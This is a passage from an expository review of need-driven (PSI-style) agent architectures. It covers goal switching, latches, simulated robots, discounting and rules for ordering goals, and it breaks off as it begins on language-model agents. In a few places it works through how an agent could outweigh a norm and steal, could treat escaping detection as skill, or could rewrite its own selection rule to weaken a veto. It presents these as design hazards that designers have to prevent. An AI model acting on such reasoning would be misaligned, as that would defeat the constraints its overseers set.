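With three needs, the order in which the agent serves them can also become irregular. Fernandes and Pires (2019), in *A switched server system semi-conjugate to a minimal interval exchange*, analysed three tanks that fill at the same constant rate and a server that drains one at a time. When the server empties a tank, it moves to the one with the largest weighted contents. If the contents are read as deficits, the server is like an agent that satisfies one need completely and then turns to the most pressing of the others. For almost all choices of weights, it settles into a repeating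 cycle. Fernandes and Pires constructed an exception in which the order never repeats, although the long-run shares of visits to the three tanks are still fixed, at about 34%, 42% and 24%.

An agent that switches only when another need reaches zero is much harder to predict. *A hybrid model for chaotic front dynamics* describes a system in which one tank fills while the others drain, and the supply moves only when a tank runs empty. With more than two tanks, this system is chaotic, so a tiny difference in the starting levels eventually leads to a completely different order of refills.

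## What have simulated agents and robots shown about switching between goals?

The two-need model leaves out other agents, who can help, get in the way or be a source of satisfaction themselves. Volkmer and Alsabah simulated groups of about ten PSI agents, each with five needs, for 5,000 time steps on a shared map where food appears at random. Each agent has an opinion of every other agent it has met, from −1 (hostile) to 1 (friendly). One scenario has a single group. The other two add a rival group, and the agents' opinions of outsiders start at about −0.9 in one and −0.5 in the other. Volkmer and Alsabah ran each scenario nine times, using three sets of agents and three random seeds.

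The agents' selection threshold of 0.02 prevented fluttering, but the published results include no comparison across thresholds and no count of switches, so it is unclear whether 0.005 would have been enough or whether 0.1 would have caused lock-in. The runs provide more evidence about which goals the agents chose.

### Attacks, friendships and rejection

Some groups were short of both certainty and competence and began by exploring, while others were short only of competence and began by attacking their own members. A successful attack adds 0.35 to the competence tank, more than any other plan. Exploring adds 0.25, and exchanging information adds only 0.05.

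The selection rule explains why this was enough. Suppose an agent has a competence deficit of 0.3 and no other deficit, and expects the payoffs that the programmers set. At the initial success probability of 1, the motive strength is 0.089 for attacking and 0.064 for exploring. Attacking a well-liked teammate also lowers affiliation by about 0.44, but the rule leaves out this loss while the agent has no affiliation deficit. Once that deficit reaches 0.1, exploring has the stronger motive. The leak alone would produce such a deficit in about 20 steps.

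This fits the timing, since most attacks within a group happened early in the run. Volkmer and Alsabah attribute the decline to the agents' experience of losing affiliation when they attacked and of some victims fighting back. Healing the injured then became the leading motive, and healing also restored affiliation.

Most agents later settled into pairs. After a meal, an agent mainly needed affiliation, certainty and competence, and exchanging information provided all three. Each pair talked until one agent got hungry, went together to the nearest food, ate and went on talking. They separated only when the food nearby ran out. The agents alternated usefully between needs, but they also became somewhat locked in to one partner, because each exchange raises an agent's opinion of its partner by 0.1 and a higher opinion makes the next exchange more rewarding. Talking to a best friend can add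 as much as 0.4 to the affiliation tank, compared with 0.2 for talking to an agent it feels neutral about.

Each time an agent tried to join a pair and was rejected, it lost 0.2 in competence and 0.15 in certainty. After enough rejections, it could turn violent. Volkmer and Alsabah interpret this as a mixture of frustration and envy, although their program has no component for either.

With a rival group present, agents redirected much of their violence toward outsiders. When an agent attacks an outsider it rates at −0.9, its affiliation falls by only 0.025 and its certainty rises by about 0.26, because the attack confirms its low opinion of the victim. Still, only a handful of agents fought, and in four of the nine runs some agents interacted socially with the other group. This usually began when an agent short of affiliation met an outsider and had nobody else to talk to.

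When opinions started at −0.5, the agents had fewer fights and more friendly contacts. This is probably partly because the formula for the certainty gained from an attack cubes the opinion score, so changing the score from −0.9 to −0.5 reduces the gain from 0.26 to 0.04. Volkmer and Alsabah chose the formula by intuition and note that psychological research does not directly support it. Other payoffs could therefore produce a different society.

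### Why a fixed latch wastes effort

Rohlfshagen and Bryson tested persistence more systematically, using a different mechanism called a *latch*. In their agents, a need takes control when its level falls below a lower threshold and keeps control until the level reaches an upper threshold. The gap between the thresholds is a reserve that gives the agent time for other activities.

Five simulated agents had to eat and drink to survive, and could groom each other or explore when neither need was pressing. Their food and water levels each fell by 0.1 per step, and eating or drinking raised the matching level by a net 1 per step. Over 15 trials of 5,000 steps, agents without a latch switched back and forth between food and water and never groomed or explored. A reserve of 10 units did not change this, but with a reserve of 100 they groomed for an average of 468 steps and explored for 2,037.

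A strict latch works badly when something interrupts the agent. Rohlfshagen and Bryson give the example of an animal that needs only five more seconds of grooming when its partner leaves. With a strict latch, the animal might spend five minutes looking for another partner.

With their settings, the waste can be large. Suppose the lower mark is 200, the upper mark is 300, and the food disappears when the agent's level is 290. If the next source is 212 steps away, the agent uses 21 units getting there and then has to eat for about 31 steps to reach 300. It takes 243 steps to gain ten units, although its reserve of 90 units above the lower mark would have lasted 900 steps.

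*Flexible latching* adds a third mark between the other two. If the agent is interrupted when the level is above this mark, it treats the need as satisfied and chooses again among its goals; otherwise, it looks for another source. The simplest setting, with the third mark equal to the lower one, worked best. With this setting, an agent that has eaten its way above the level at which hunger took control reconsiders its goals whenever it is interrupted.

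The table gives the average number of steps for a reserve of 100. Useful actions are eating, drinking, grooming and exploring, but not looking for food, water or partners.

| Interruptions each time the agent pursues a need | Exploring, strict latch | Exploring, flexible latch | All useful actions, strict latch | All useful actions, flexible latch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,037 | 2,037 | 3,498 | 3,498 |
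| 1 | 1,119 | 1,723 | 2,627 | 3,195 |
| 3 | 57 | 1,458 | 1,493 | 2,906 |
| 5 | 0 | 1,222 | 1,028 | 2,666 |

Flexible latching helped less in a second, more natural world, where food and water lay in random places and ran out as the agents used them. With a reserve of 100, it raised exploring from 689 to 1,289 steps but made no significant difference to grooming. With a reserve of 10, it brought no significant benefit.

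Rohlfshagen and Bryson also made survival harder by reducing the lower mark to 40 and the reserve to 5. Their death figures appear to give the average number of steps, out of 5,000, that an agent spent dead. With two interruptions, the figure was 4,551 for the strict latch and 861 for the flexible one. They then added an emergency rule that let hunger interrupt drinking, or thirst interrupt eating, once a level fell to 20. This reduced the flexible latch's figure from 861 to 417. With only one interruption, however, the extra switching raised the figure from 0 to 60.

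These latches respond to the level of a single need, whereas PSI's selection threshold applies when the agent compares two motives. When food disappears, a PSI agent's expected success or urgency should fall, which weakens the food motive. But if the threshold is high, the agent may still look for more food as persistently as one with a strict latch. A designer could imitate the flexible latch by setting the threshold to zero for one comparison after each interruption.

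### ERGo: goals that gain strength while they wait

Gaudl and Bryson (2014), in *Extended Ramp Goal Module*, replaced the latch with a mechanism called ERGo, which they designed for characters in computer games. Each goal has an activation number, and the goal with the highest number controls the agent. At each step, the number changes in one of four ways, where *i* is a fixed increment and *µ* a multiplier between 1 and 2:

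- waiting goal: activation + *i*
- active goal: activation + *µ* × *i*
- urgent goal: activation × *µ*
- goal reached: activation returns to its starting value once the goal's "stickiness" has run out

Stickiness is the number of extra steps the agent continues after reaching its goal. These steps build up a reserve, as a latch does. The active goal gains activation faster than waiting goals, so it stays ahead until the agent reaches it, something interrupts the agent, or another goal becomes urgent.

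Urgent goals take over after a short delay. Suppose *i* is 1, *µ* is 1.5, the active goal stands at 30 and a waiting goal at 10 becomes urgent. The urgent goal rises to 15, 22.5, 33.8 and 50.6, and overtakes the active goal on the fourth step. If the urgent goal had just returned to a starting value of 1, it would need ten steps. An ERGo agent may therefore be slowest to react to an emergency in a need it has only just satisfied.

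The level of a need affects this calculation only through the signals for urgency and success. This makes ERGo easy to add to an existing program, but it also means that ERGo treats a slight shortage the same as a moderate one. An active goal that the agent cannot reach also keeps extending its lead over the waiting goals, so the agent stays locked into that goal unless it is interrupted or another goal becomes urgent.

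Gaudl and Bryson compared ERGo with the strict and flexible latches in a similar simulated world. The lower mark was 40 and the reserve 4.5. They ran 15 trials per setting, or 50 where the results were stable. Without interruptions, all the agents survived. As interruptions increased, most agents with the strict latch died, and ERGo's agents survived better than those with the flexible latch. ERGo's agents also ate and drank more than the flexible-latch agents until there were about eight interruptions per goal.

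Gaudl and Bryson measure the gain by where the curve for deaths crosses the curve for eating and drinking. The curves crossed at two interruptions per goal for ERGo and at less than one for the flexible latch. The result depends on the settings, and Gaudl and Bryson acknowledge that a different reserve or lower mark might have helped the flexible latch. They also acknowledge that the latch used free time more efficiently than ERGo.

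### Why animals may keep eating once they start

Biologists have a different explanation for persistence. Houston and Sumida proposed in 1985 that an activity strengthens its own motive for a while. In the version that Marshall and colleagues use, the tendency to eat is the food deficit plus a feedback term:

change in feedback per unit of time = *β* × (rate at which the deficit falls) − *α* × feedback

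Here *β* is the strength of the effect and *α* is how fast it fades. If the animal eats at a steady rate *g*, the feedback builds up to *βg*/*α*. In one of Marshall and colleagues' examples, *β* is 2, *α* is 1 and *g* is 0.2, so the feedback approaches 0.4. At the start of a meal, the feedback grows faster than the deficit shrinks, so the tendency to eat increases.

In a long meal, this feedback works much like a selection threshold. The animal leaves the food when its water deficit exceeds its food deficit by about 0.4, as long as any feedback from its last drink has faded. But the feedback depends on actual eating, so it fades if the food runs out, and the animal becomes easier to distract. A fixed threshold lacks this safeguard, although feedback that fades slowly could still keep the animal at an empty source for some time.

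Houston and Sumida compared their model with an earlier one by Ludlow, in which the current activity suppresses all others. They tested both against data on what animals do after interruptions of different lengths. Both models fit the data, so the timing of an animal's switches may not reveal the mechanism that made it persist. Anyone who tried to infer a PSI threshold from a person's switches between goals would face the same problem.

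Marshall and colleagues added cross-inhibition to Houston and Sumida's model. With positive feedback alone, their simulated animal switched frequently and at regular intervals. Cross-inhibition made it switch less often and made the intervals irregular, as they sometimes are in barbary doves. Performance differed by an average of just over 12% between the best and worst settings they tried, so even poor settings reduced it only moderately in this model.

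### Should an agent commit to one need at all?

Latches, ramps and thresholds are all based on the assumption that one need should control the agent at a time. Tyrrell (1993) tested that assumption in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, using a simulated animal that had to find food and water, avoid predators and hazards, keep clean and mate. He compared five schemes for choosing actions, running each 6,600 times across four versions of the environment. He scored them by the animal's genetic fitness, a measure of reproductive success.

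| Scheme | How it chooses | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Drives | acts on the strongest drive alone | 6.23 |
| Lorenz | motives build up over time and drain through action | 2.71 |
| Rigid hierarchy | chooses a need, then a type of behaviour, then an action | 6.11 |
| Maes | activation spreads through a network of behaviours | 0.25 |
| Extended Rosenblatt and Payton | combines the preferences of all needs for each action | 8.31 |

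The drives scheme is the closest to PSI. Tyrrell's first version could not take advantage of opportunities, and it dithered. He fixed this by making each drive depend on both the animal's deficit and what was available around it. An animal standing next to water then has a stronger drive to drink than one that only remembers a distant pond, so it tends to stay and drink.

The expected-success term in PSI should have a similar effect. Suppose an engine has deficits of 0.5 in both water and oil. At the pond, its expected success is 0.9 for water and 0.7 for oil. Multiplying deficit by expected success puts water ahead by 0.45 to 0.35 before any threshold applies.

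The most successful scheme considers all needs together instead of selecting one. If there is food to the west and a hazard nearby, it can send the animal west, both toward the food and away from the hazard. The drives scheme would serve only the stronger need and might send the animal south, directly away from the hazard. Volkmer and Alsabah's rule, which sums over all needs, provides part of this benefit, but Dörner's simple product does not.

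Lorenz's scheme, the source of PSI's tanks, made Tyrrell's simulated animal concentrate on one type of behaviour, but Tyrrell could not keep the tank levels in line with the animal's real shortages. No fixed filling rate worked everywhere, because the time needed to find water varied with the environment and with how well the animal knew it. PSI avoids this problem by measuring material needs such as water directly, although Dörner's accumulating urge could still stop matching the actual deficit.

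Tyrrell warns that small differences in fitness mean little because parts of the test are arbitrary. Bryson's *Hierarchy and sequence vs full parallelism in action selection* also challenges his result in favour of combining preferences. Bryson tested a different reactive hierarchy in Tyrrell's environment, and it outperformed the fully parallel systems. An agent that commits to goals may therefore still do well if it can react quickly enough.

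### Robots with artificial hormones

Responding to what is nearby helps an agent persist, but it can also trap it. Avila-García and Cañamero describe this problem in AISB's *Proceedings of the Symposium on Agents that Want and Like* (2005), published by a British society for AI research. They built small Lego robots that had to keep up their energy and temperature in an arena one metre square. Dark patches on the floor served as food and bright ones as heat. The strength of each motive was

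deficit + deficit × *α* × strength of the nearby cue

where *α* sets how much attention the robot pays to its surroundings. The rule worked for a robot on its own. When two robots shared the arena, however, one could block the other's access to a resource or push it away. A robot sometimes kept consuming the resource it had found until its other need killed it.

Avila-García and Cañamero added an artificial hormone whose level rose with the robot's risk of death and when the robot saw its competitor. As the hormone rose, *α* fell. For example, a robot standing on food might have an energy deficit of 0.4 and a temperature deficit of 0.6, with no heat nearby. If the food cue is at its full strength of 1 and *α* is 1, the energy motive is 0.8 and the temperature motive is 0.6, so the robot keeps eating. If the hormone lowers *α* to 0.3, the energy motive drops to 0.52 and the robot leaves to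 find heat.

The hormone also switched off the robot's reaction to its bumpers when the competitor was in front of it and its own risk of death was low. The robot then pushed the competitor away, which an observer might take for aggression. At higher risk, it avoided the competitor, which might look like fear. These observations come from 16 runs of about five minutes each.

In another experiment, a predator robot chased and damaged a prey robot, which could repair itself at a nest. The prey could see only what was in front of it and easily lost sight of the predator. A second hormone kept the danger affecting the prey's decisions after each sighting. Each sighting released some hormone, of which 98% remained after each step, so half was left after about 34 steps. At its maximum, the hormone added 0.5 to the prey's reading of its own damage, even if the prey was undamaged.

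In 16 runs of 1,600 steps, prey with the hormone spent significantly more time looking for and using the nest, and interrupted feeding and warming more often. The hormone therefore made them less persistent in some goals and more persistent in another. A higher selection threshold could not do this, because it would protect whichever goal was active, including feeding while the predator was close. Avila-García and Cañamero report that the hormones made the robots' behaviour more stable and improved their ability to survive, but refer to other papers for the figures.

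Pleasure can also influence a robot's choices. In *Hedonic quality or reward?*, Lewis and Cañamero gave a robot pleasure from satisfying its needs, as in PSI, and also pleasure unrelated to them. They found that even the unrelated pleasure could help the robot stay within safe limits and adapt more flexibly.

### Filters, commitment and self-sustaining goals

Luc Beaudoin and Aaron Sloman proposed a filter on new motives, which they illustrated with a robot nursemaid looking after a room full of babies. A new motive gets the robot's attention only if its *insistence*, a quick estimate of its importance and urgency, exceeds the filter's threshold. The filter can therefore block a motive before the robot compares it with others, whereas PSI's selection threshold acts after that comparison. Filtering early saves thinking time, but the robot may miss a serious problem if the quick estimate is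 too low.

Randall O'Reilly and colleagues distinguish between selecting a goal and pursuing it. During selection, the agent weighs the costs and benefits of its options. Once it commits to a goal, it concentrates on reaching it and judges events largely by whether they bring that goal closer. A PSI agent has no such moment of commitment. Commitment should reduce dithering, but the agent then needs a reliable way to recognise when to give up.

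Jan Tekülve and Gregor Schöner model intentions as patterns of activity in simulated groups of neurons. Once a pattern has formed, the neurons keep each other active and suppress competing patterns, so small changes in input do not disrupt it. The pattern ends when another group of neurons detects that the agent has met its goal. This mechanism closely resembles cross-inhibition, with an explicit stop signal.

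No study appears to have directly tested any of these three proposals against a PSI-style threshold. Rohlfshagen and Bryson compared different latches, Gaudl and Bryson compared ERGo with latches, and Marshall and colleagues compared positive feedback with and without cross-inhibition. Volkmer and Alsabah used a PSI threshold but tested no alternative. Gaudl and Bryson's simulated world would suit a direct test because it already varies the number of interruptions and records both deaths and time spent on useful actions.

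## Are the priorities of a need-driven agent predictable?

A PSI agent uses a fixed rule to calculate the strength of each motive from deficits, weights and success estimates. The resulting ranking changes as its needs grow or are satisfied, so the agent has no fixed list of priorities, such as safety first and the assigned job second. Anyone who can read the deficits, weights and estimates can work out what the agent will do next, but without that information its choices can look erratic.

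### A fixed rule with changing results

Kolonin and Krykov (2026), in *Computational Concept of the Psyche*, keep the fixed and changing parts separate in their own design for a need-driven agent. For each need, they calculate

motivation = lasting priority × current dissatisfaction

The lasting priorities form the agent's "personality profile", which stays constant in the short term, but the ranking of its needs can still reverse as its deficits change. Suppose an engine has a priority of 1 for water and 1.5 for oil. In the morning its deficits are 0.6 in water and 0.3 in oil. Multiplying each deficit by its priority puts water ahead, 0.60 to 0.45. By the afternoon the deficits are 0.2 and 0.5, and oil leads by 0.75 to 0.20.

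Economists describe changing tastes in a similar way. In one example from *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a person's enjoyment depends on what they are used to:

new habit = *α* × old habit + (1 − *α*) × consumption

With an *α* of 0.9, a habit of 10 and consumption of 20 produce a new habit of 11. The person's tastes keep changing, but anyone who knows the rule and the person's consumption can calculate them. In a PSI agent, the level of a tank corresponds to the habit.

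In the models that *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (2026) discusses, people observe their own preferences, but an analyst sees only their choices and therefore treats their behaviour as random. Past choices still help the analyst predict behaviour if preferences change slowly. For example, an observer who has just watched the engine fill its water tank can guess that it won't look for water soon.

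Even a developer who can read the level of every need tank will predict an agent's next choice more reliably than its next hundred, because success estimates change with experience, food comes into view unexpectedly, and a tiny measurement error can decide between two nearly equal goals.

### Weights are exchange rates

A need's priority is its weight multiplied by its deficit, so a need with a weight of 1 and a deficit of 0.9 takes priority over one with a weight of 3 and a deficit of 0.25, by 0.90 to 0.75. The weights only set how much each unit of deficit counts. Here, one unit in the heavier need counts as much as three units in the lighter one.

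Because a deficit can't exceed 1, the heavier need always beats this rival once its own deficit passes one third, but only if both plans are equally likely to succeed and the urges grow in proportion to the deficits. If the agent squares its deficits, as MicroPsi does, the heavier need is certain to win only above a deficit of about 0.58. A need with a high weight can also lose if its plan is unlikely to succeed.

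A designer could raise the weight further. With a weight above 20, a deficit of 0.05 would outrank any single deficit in a need with a weight of 1. But the agent would then react to trivial shortages, since a deficit of 0.01 in the heavily weighted need would count as much as one of 0.2 in the other.

Weights can also affect whether an agent learns at all. Kolonin and Krykov trained an agent to play single-player ping-pong, with positive feedback for hitting the ball and negative feedback for missing it. When the agent gave both kinds of feedback equal weight, it learned more slowly and in some settings never learned the game. They attribute this to negative feedback discouraging exploration. When positive feedback had priority, the agent learned in every setting.

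### A norm that other needs can outbid

Legitimacy, the need to follow norms the agent has internalized, is the part of PSI that most resembles a conscience. But PSI models it as a tank with a weight, like other needs, so the agent can act on a stronger need instead.

Suppose an engine has a norm against taking oil from another engine's store. Its energy need has a weight of 1 and a deficit of 0.9. Its legitimacy need has a weight of 3 and a deficit of 0.25, left over from an earlier breach. Taking the oil would lower its energy deficit by 0.4 but raise its legitimacy deficit by 0.2. Making amends for the earlier breach would lower its legitimacy deficit by 0.2. If both plans are certain to work, the simple product of weighted urge and expected success is 0.90 for energy and 0.75 for legitimacy, so the engine takes the oil.

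This rule leaves out the damage that taking the oil does to legitimacy. Volkmer and Alsabah's rule includes it, but multiplies the expected damage by the present deficit. Their agents had no legitimacy need, but the same formula would give the theft a score of 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.21. If the engine had a clean record and a full legitimacy tank, the second term would be zero and the score would rise to 0.36, so an engine that has always behaved well would have a stronger motive to steal than one that has already broken the norm.

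MicroPsi has a partial remedy, because events that the agent merely anticipates can also drain a tank:

anticipated loss = certainty × (1 − skill) × loss / (1 + discount × time left)

Skill is the agent's chance of avoiding the harm. If the agent is certain of an immediate legitimacy loss of 0.2 and has no skill at avoiding it, it anticipates the full 0.2. With a skill of 0.9, it anticipates only 0.02. A designer would have to keep the ability to escape detection from counting as skill, or the norm would restrain agents less if they were better at escaping detection.

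### Are changing preferences irrational?

One objection to need-driven agents is that others could exploit their changing preferences. The usual argument for this is the *money pump*. *Dynamic Choice* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007) gives the example of Alex, who prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A. He starts with C and $100, and pays a dollar each time he trades for a computer he prefers. After three trades he has C again and only $97.

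A PSI agent's preferences can't form a loop at any one moment, because each motive has a single strength. If water ranks above oil and oil ranks above exploring, water also ranks above exploring. But a trader could still profit by waiting for the ranking to change. Suppose an engine holds a voucher for oil and pays a coin to exchange it for a water voucher when it gets thirsty. If it then finds a puddle and drinks, it may pay another coin to change back, which leaves it with its original voucher and two fewer coins.

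The usual reply is that a preference can depend on the agent's state and still be consistent. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) describes a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee right after dinner, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. The diner is less hungry at each choice, so the preferences only seem to form a loop like Alex's.

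Schuck-Paim and colleagues tested this idea on starlings that chose between a larger, later portion of food and a smaller, earlier one. Earlier studies had found that adding an inferior third option could change an animal's preference between the other two, which looked irrational. But the third option also changes how much the animal eats during training. When the researchers varied the birds' food intake without offering a third option, the birds with less food preferred the larger portion more strongly. When they did offer one, they found a similar difference, though it narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.06). In another group, they used extra food to equalise intake, and the difference disappeared. Each of these last two groups had only six birds, so the experiment could easily have missed a small remaining effect, but it shows how hunger can make consistent choices look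 inconsistent.

Philosophers also disagree about what a money pump proves. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) questions whether being exploitable is always irrational. *a confusion about preference orderings* points out that an agent that keeps paying to cycle between three states may like that sequence of events. Even if the engine does, it still runs out of coins, which is a problem for its owner. The engine could avoid the loss by estimating, before it pays for a swap, how long its thirst will last.

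To look ahead in this way, the agent must judge each future moment by the needs it will have then. *Here, there and everywhere* (Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo, 2026) studies agents that instead judge the whole future by their present state. If such an engine were thirsty, it might load its cart with nothing but water for a two-day trip. After its first drink, it would prefer to have brought oil. Its plans are inconsistent even though the rule that produces them never changes.

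Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo compare three ways to handle this problem. A *pre-committed* agent makes a plan and sticks to it. A *naive* agent keeps replanning as if each new plan were final. A *sophisticated* agent chooses a plan that it will have no reason to abandon later. An engine that planned a long trip using its present urges, as Dörner describes them, would be naive in this sense.

### One objective behind the changing choices

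An agent can avoid that inconsistency if a single objective covers all its internal states. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, provide one by deriving rewards from needs. They first combine all the needs into one number, the *drive*, which measures how far the agent is from its set points:

drive = (sum over all needs of |set point − level|^*n*)^(1/*m*)

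The exponents *n* and *m* control how steeply the drive rises. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

reward = drive before − drive after

A reinforcement learning agent tries to maximise its total reward, usually with a *discount factor* γ below 1, by which it multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that maximises this total also minimises its total discounted distance from the set points. In the sum of rewards, each intermediate drive appears once as the "after" of one step and once as the "before" of the next, which leaves

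total reward = initial drive − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive

The initial drive is the same for every plan, so the plan with the most reward is the one with the least drive.

Suppose an agent starts with a drive of 10. One route takes it to 5 and then to 0, while another takes it to 20 and then to 0. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the rewards add up to 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5 on the first route and −10 + 0.9 × 20 = 8 on the second. Without discounting, both totals would be 10, and the agent would have no reason to avoid the dangerous route. Keramati and Gutkin therefore argue that animals need to discount future rewards to stay stable.

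Their proof covers paths that end at the set points, but an engine with leaking tanks cannot stay there permanently. The same algebra still works for an engine that runs indefinitely, as long as its drive stays within a fixed limit.

This agent's choices between water and oil still change with the levels in its tanks, but its objective stays the same. Such an agent can also act before a deficit exists. In one simulation, an agent learned to warm itself at a cue that came before an injection of alcohol, which would lower its temperature. Someone who knew only that its temperature was normal would not have expected this.

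The needs also interact more than they do in Dörner's simple product. Keramati and Gutkin choose *n* larger than *m*, so a shortage in one need reduces the reward for satisfying another. If *n* is 4 and *m* is 2, reducing a water deficit from 4 to 3 brings a reward of 7 when the oil tank is full, but only about 3.1 when the oil deficit is 5. An observer therefore has to know the levels of all the agent's tanks to predict how hard it will work for water.

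The guarantee also depends on the reward containing nothing but drive reduction. Keramati and Gutkin model very tasty food by adding a bonus *T* to the reward, and their simulated agents then eat past their set point. If the drive is the squared deficit of a single need and each refill adds an amount *K*, the bonus raises the level the agent maintains by *T*/(2*K*). With a refill of two litres and a bonus of 4, an engine with a set point of ten litres would behave as if its set point were eleven. An engineer who adds a bonus for a useful task could shift a set point in the same way without noticing.

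Keramati and Gutkin's theory covers only rewards based on a regulated internal variable, and they leave social rewards and novelty to future work. PSI assumes that affiliation, certainty and legitimacy also have such variables, which it calls tanks. An engineer could therefore put them into the formula, but the evidence on hunger and thirst wouldn't show that these tanks describe people correctly.

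### Preferences that reverse as time passes

Keramati and Gutkin's proof uses a constant discount factor. Bach's MicroPsi uses *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the effect of an anticipated event by 1 + discount × time left. This can reverse a preference between two events as they get closer, even if no tank's level changes.

Suppose an agent can have either a small battery charge worth 0.4 at step 10 or a large one worth 0.8 at step 15. The table compares hyperbolic discounting with a discount of 1 to exponential discounting with a factor of 0.9 per step.

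| Current step | Small charge, hyperbolic | Large charge, hyperbolic | Small charge, exponential | Large charge, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.036 | 0.050 | 0.139 | 0.165 |
| 6 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.262 | 0.310 |
| 9 | 0.200 | 0.114 | 0.360 | 0.425 |

An agent that chooses by the hyperbolic values plans to wait for the large charge but switches to the small one after step 6. With exponential discounting, the large charge is always worth more than the small one by the same ratio.

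Bach justifies hyperbolic discounting by saying that the agent should care less about more distant events, but exponential discounting achieves this too. Hyperbolic discounting makes more sense in a model of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments suggesting that humans and other animals often reverse their preferences as a small reward comes closer. Its example is someone who always means to start saving for retirement but keeps buying one more trivial indulgence first. An engineer who wants an agent to keep to its plans has no obvious reason to copy these reversals.

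Even exponential discounting can cause the problem if each need has its own discount factor. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent that either works or plays at each step. Play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. Adding up the discounted values gives:

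| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. The next day it faces the same choice and plays again, so it ends up following the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proved that this problem is general. If the needs' discount factors can differ, no combined reward that depends only on the present state and action can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, including that the agent's plans stay consistent. To meet these conditions, the agent has to keep track of some of its history, such as whether it has already played. A designer can make this possible with one extra parameter per need, or avoid the problem by giving all needs the same discount factor.

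### Other ways of ordering goals

A designer who finds PSI's changing rankings too hard to predict has several alternatives. The table shows what the engine with the norm against taking oil would do first under each one, using the same deficits, weights and effects as before.

| Rule | First choice |
|---|---|
| PSI's simple product | take the oil |
| Strict order with legitimacy first | make amends |
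| Hard constraint against taking the oil | make amends |
| Single utility function | make amends, unless the energy deficit exceeds 0.95 |
| Voting with a required lead of 0.25 | do nothing |

With a *strict priority order*, an observer can predict the agent's priority just by knowing which tanks are below their set points. But a leaking tank is almost always slightly below its set point, so the top need would rarely leave time for the others. If the agent can't satisfy the top need, it may never turn to the rest. A designer can make the agent ignore small deficits, but its behaviour then depends on the chosen cut-off. Even with legitimacy ranked first, the engine takes the oil once it has made amends and its legitimacy tank is full, because energy is then its most pressing need. To prevent this, the engine would have to compare the predicted results of each plan, with legitimacy first.

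A *hard constraint* removes forbidden plans before the motives compete. Kolonin and Krykov's design includes two tables of built-in constraints, one for things that can't happen together and one for things that must. An observer who knows the constraints can rule out some actions without knowing any need levels. Weights allow this only if one of them is extreme. But an engine banned from taking another engine's oil will run dry next to a full store if it finds no other oil. The ban works only if the engine recognises whose oil it is, which it may fail to do when its resolution level is low. Two constraints can also conflict and leave no permitted action. Kolonin and Krykov report no test of these constraints; their ping-pong experiment compared priorities and learning strategies.

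A *single utility function* gives every possible outcome one score. In the table, the engine minimises the sum of its weighted squared deficits. Taking the oil improves its energy score by 0.56 and worsens its legitimacy score by 0.42, a net gain of 0.14. Making amends gains 0.18, so the engine does that first. Unlike PSI's simple product, this rule includes the damage to legitimacy, and anyone who knows the function can calculate when the engine will steal. But the designer has to decide in advance how much each need counts against the others, and a large enough energy gain can still outweigh a breach. After making amends, the engine would take the oil, because the same breach would now worsen its legitimacy score by only 0.18. To stop it from stealing even when it has an empty energy tank and a clean record, the legitimacy weight would have to be above about 16.

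*Voting among drives* is closer to PSI. Slime Mold Time Mold's *The Mind in the Wheel*, an openly speculative psychology essay series, proposes that each drive casts more votes the further it is from its target, and that vital drives such as breathing may get extra votes. A drive can also vote against an action predicted to cause harm, even if its current deficit is zero. A full legitimacy tank could then vote against the theft, which it can't do under Volkmer and Alsabah's rule. Actions that serve several drives tend to win, so an observer can expect compromises.

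In this proposal, the winner also needs a clear lead. If "drink coffee" gets 151 votes and "run to catch the bus" gets 152, the person stands still and misses the bus. PSI's selection threshold would let the current motive continue, but here a close vote stops all action. With 0.90 votes for energy and 0.75 for legitimacy, the engine in the table does nothing. Its energy votes can't exceed 1, so it would stay still until its tank was empty unless its legitimacy votes changed. Slime Mold Time Mold also suggests that people struggle to write term papers because no drive votes for writing them. An agent would need a drive for its assigned job, or at least one that the job helps satisfy.

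A designer could give legitimacy a veto instead of extra votes. *Why Not Subagents?* examines groups in which every member has a veto, using the example of two friends sharing a pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one blocks any change from mushroom to anchovy and the other blocks any change from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom. Both do better by agreeing in advance to waive some of these vetoes at random, with the probabilities set so that they get pepperoni more often, mushroom less often, and anchovy as often as before. The essay concludes that such a group has an incentive to become a single utility maximiser, although one of its authors had earlier defended the veto model.

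The argument is an informal sketch that assumes the members can make binding agreements and expect the same future offers. The needs in Dörner's engine can't negotiate, so a veto for legitimacy would stay in place. But if an agent could rewrite its own selection rule, it might weaken the veto to serve its other needs better, and the designer would have to prevent that separately.

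## What happens when such drives are built into language-model agents?

A *language model* generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It becomes an agent when software turns its output into actions, such as sending a message or buying shares. Developers usually give the agent its goal in a *prompt*, the text that the model reads before it responds. To add PSI-style needs, a developer can either store them as numbers and let a fixed rule choose the action, as in Dörner's engine, or describe them in the prompt and let the model choose. A detailed design with stored needs and a fixed rule has been proposed but not yet built, while several experiments have tested needs and goals described in the prompt.

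### Needs for a conversation

*A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, 2026) adapts OpenPsi, the OpenCog descendant of PSI theory, to agents that mainly talk. Such an agent needs competence, uncertainty reduction, affiliation, affinity (the quality of its contact with the user), legitimacy, nurturing and aesthetic coherence, but has no physical needs such as water. The agent should keep each need within an acceptable range, so it should not try to nurture the user without limit.

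On every turn of the conversation, the agent goes through ten stages:

1. *Perception:* it encodes the user's message and the context.
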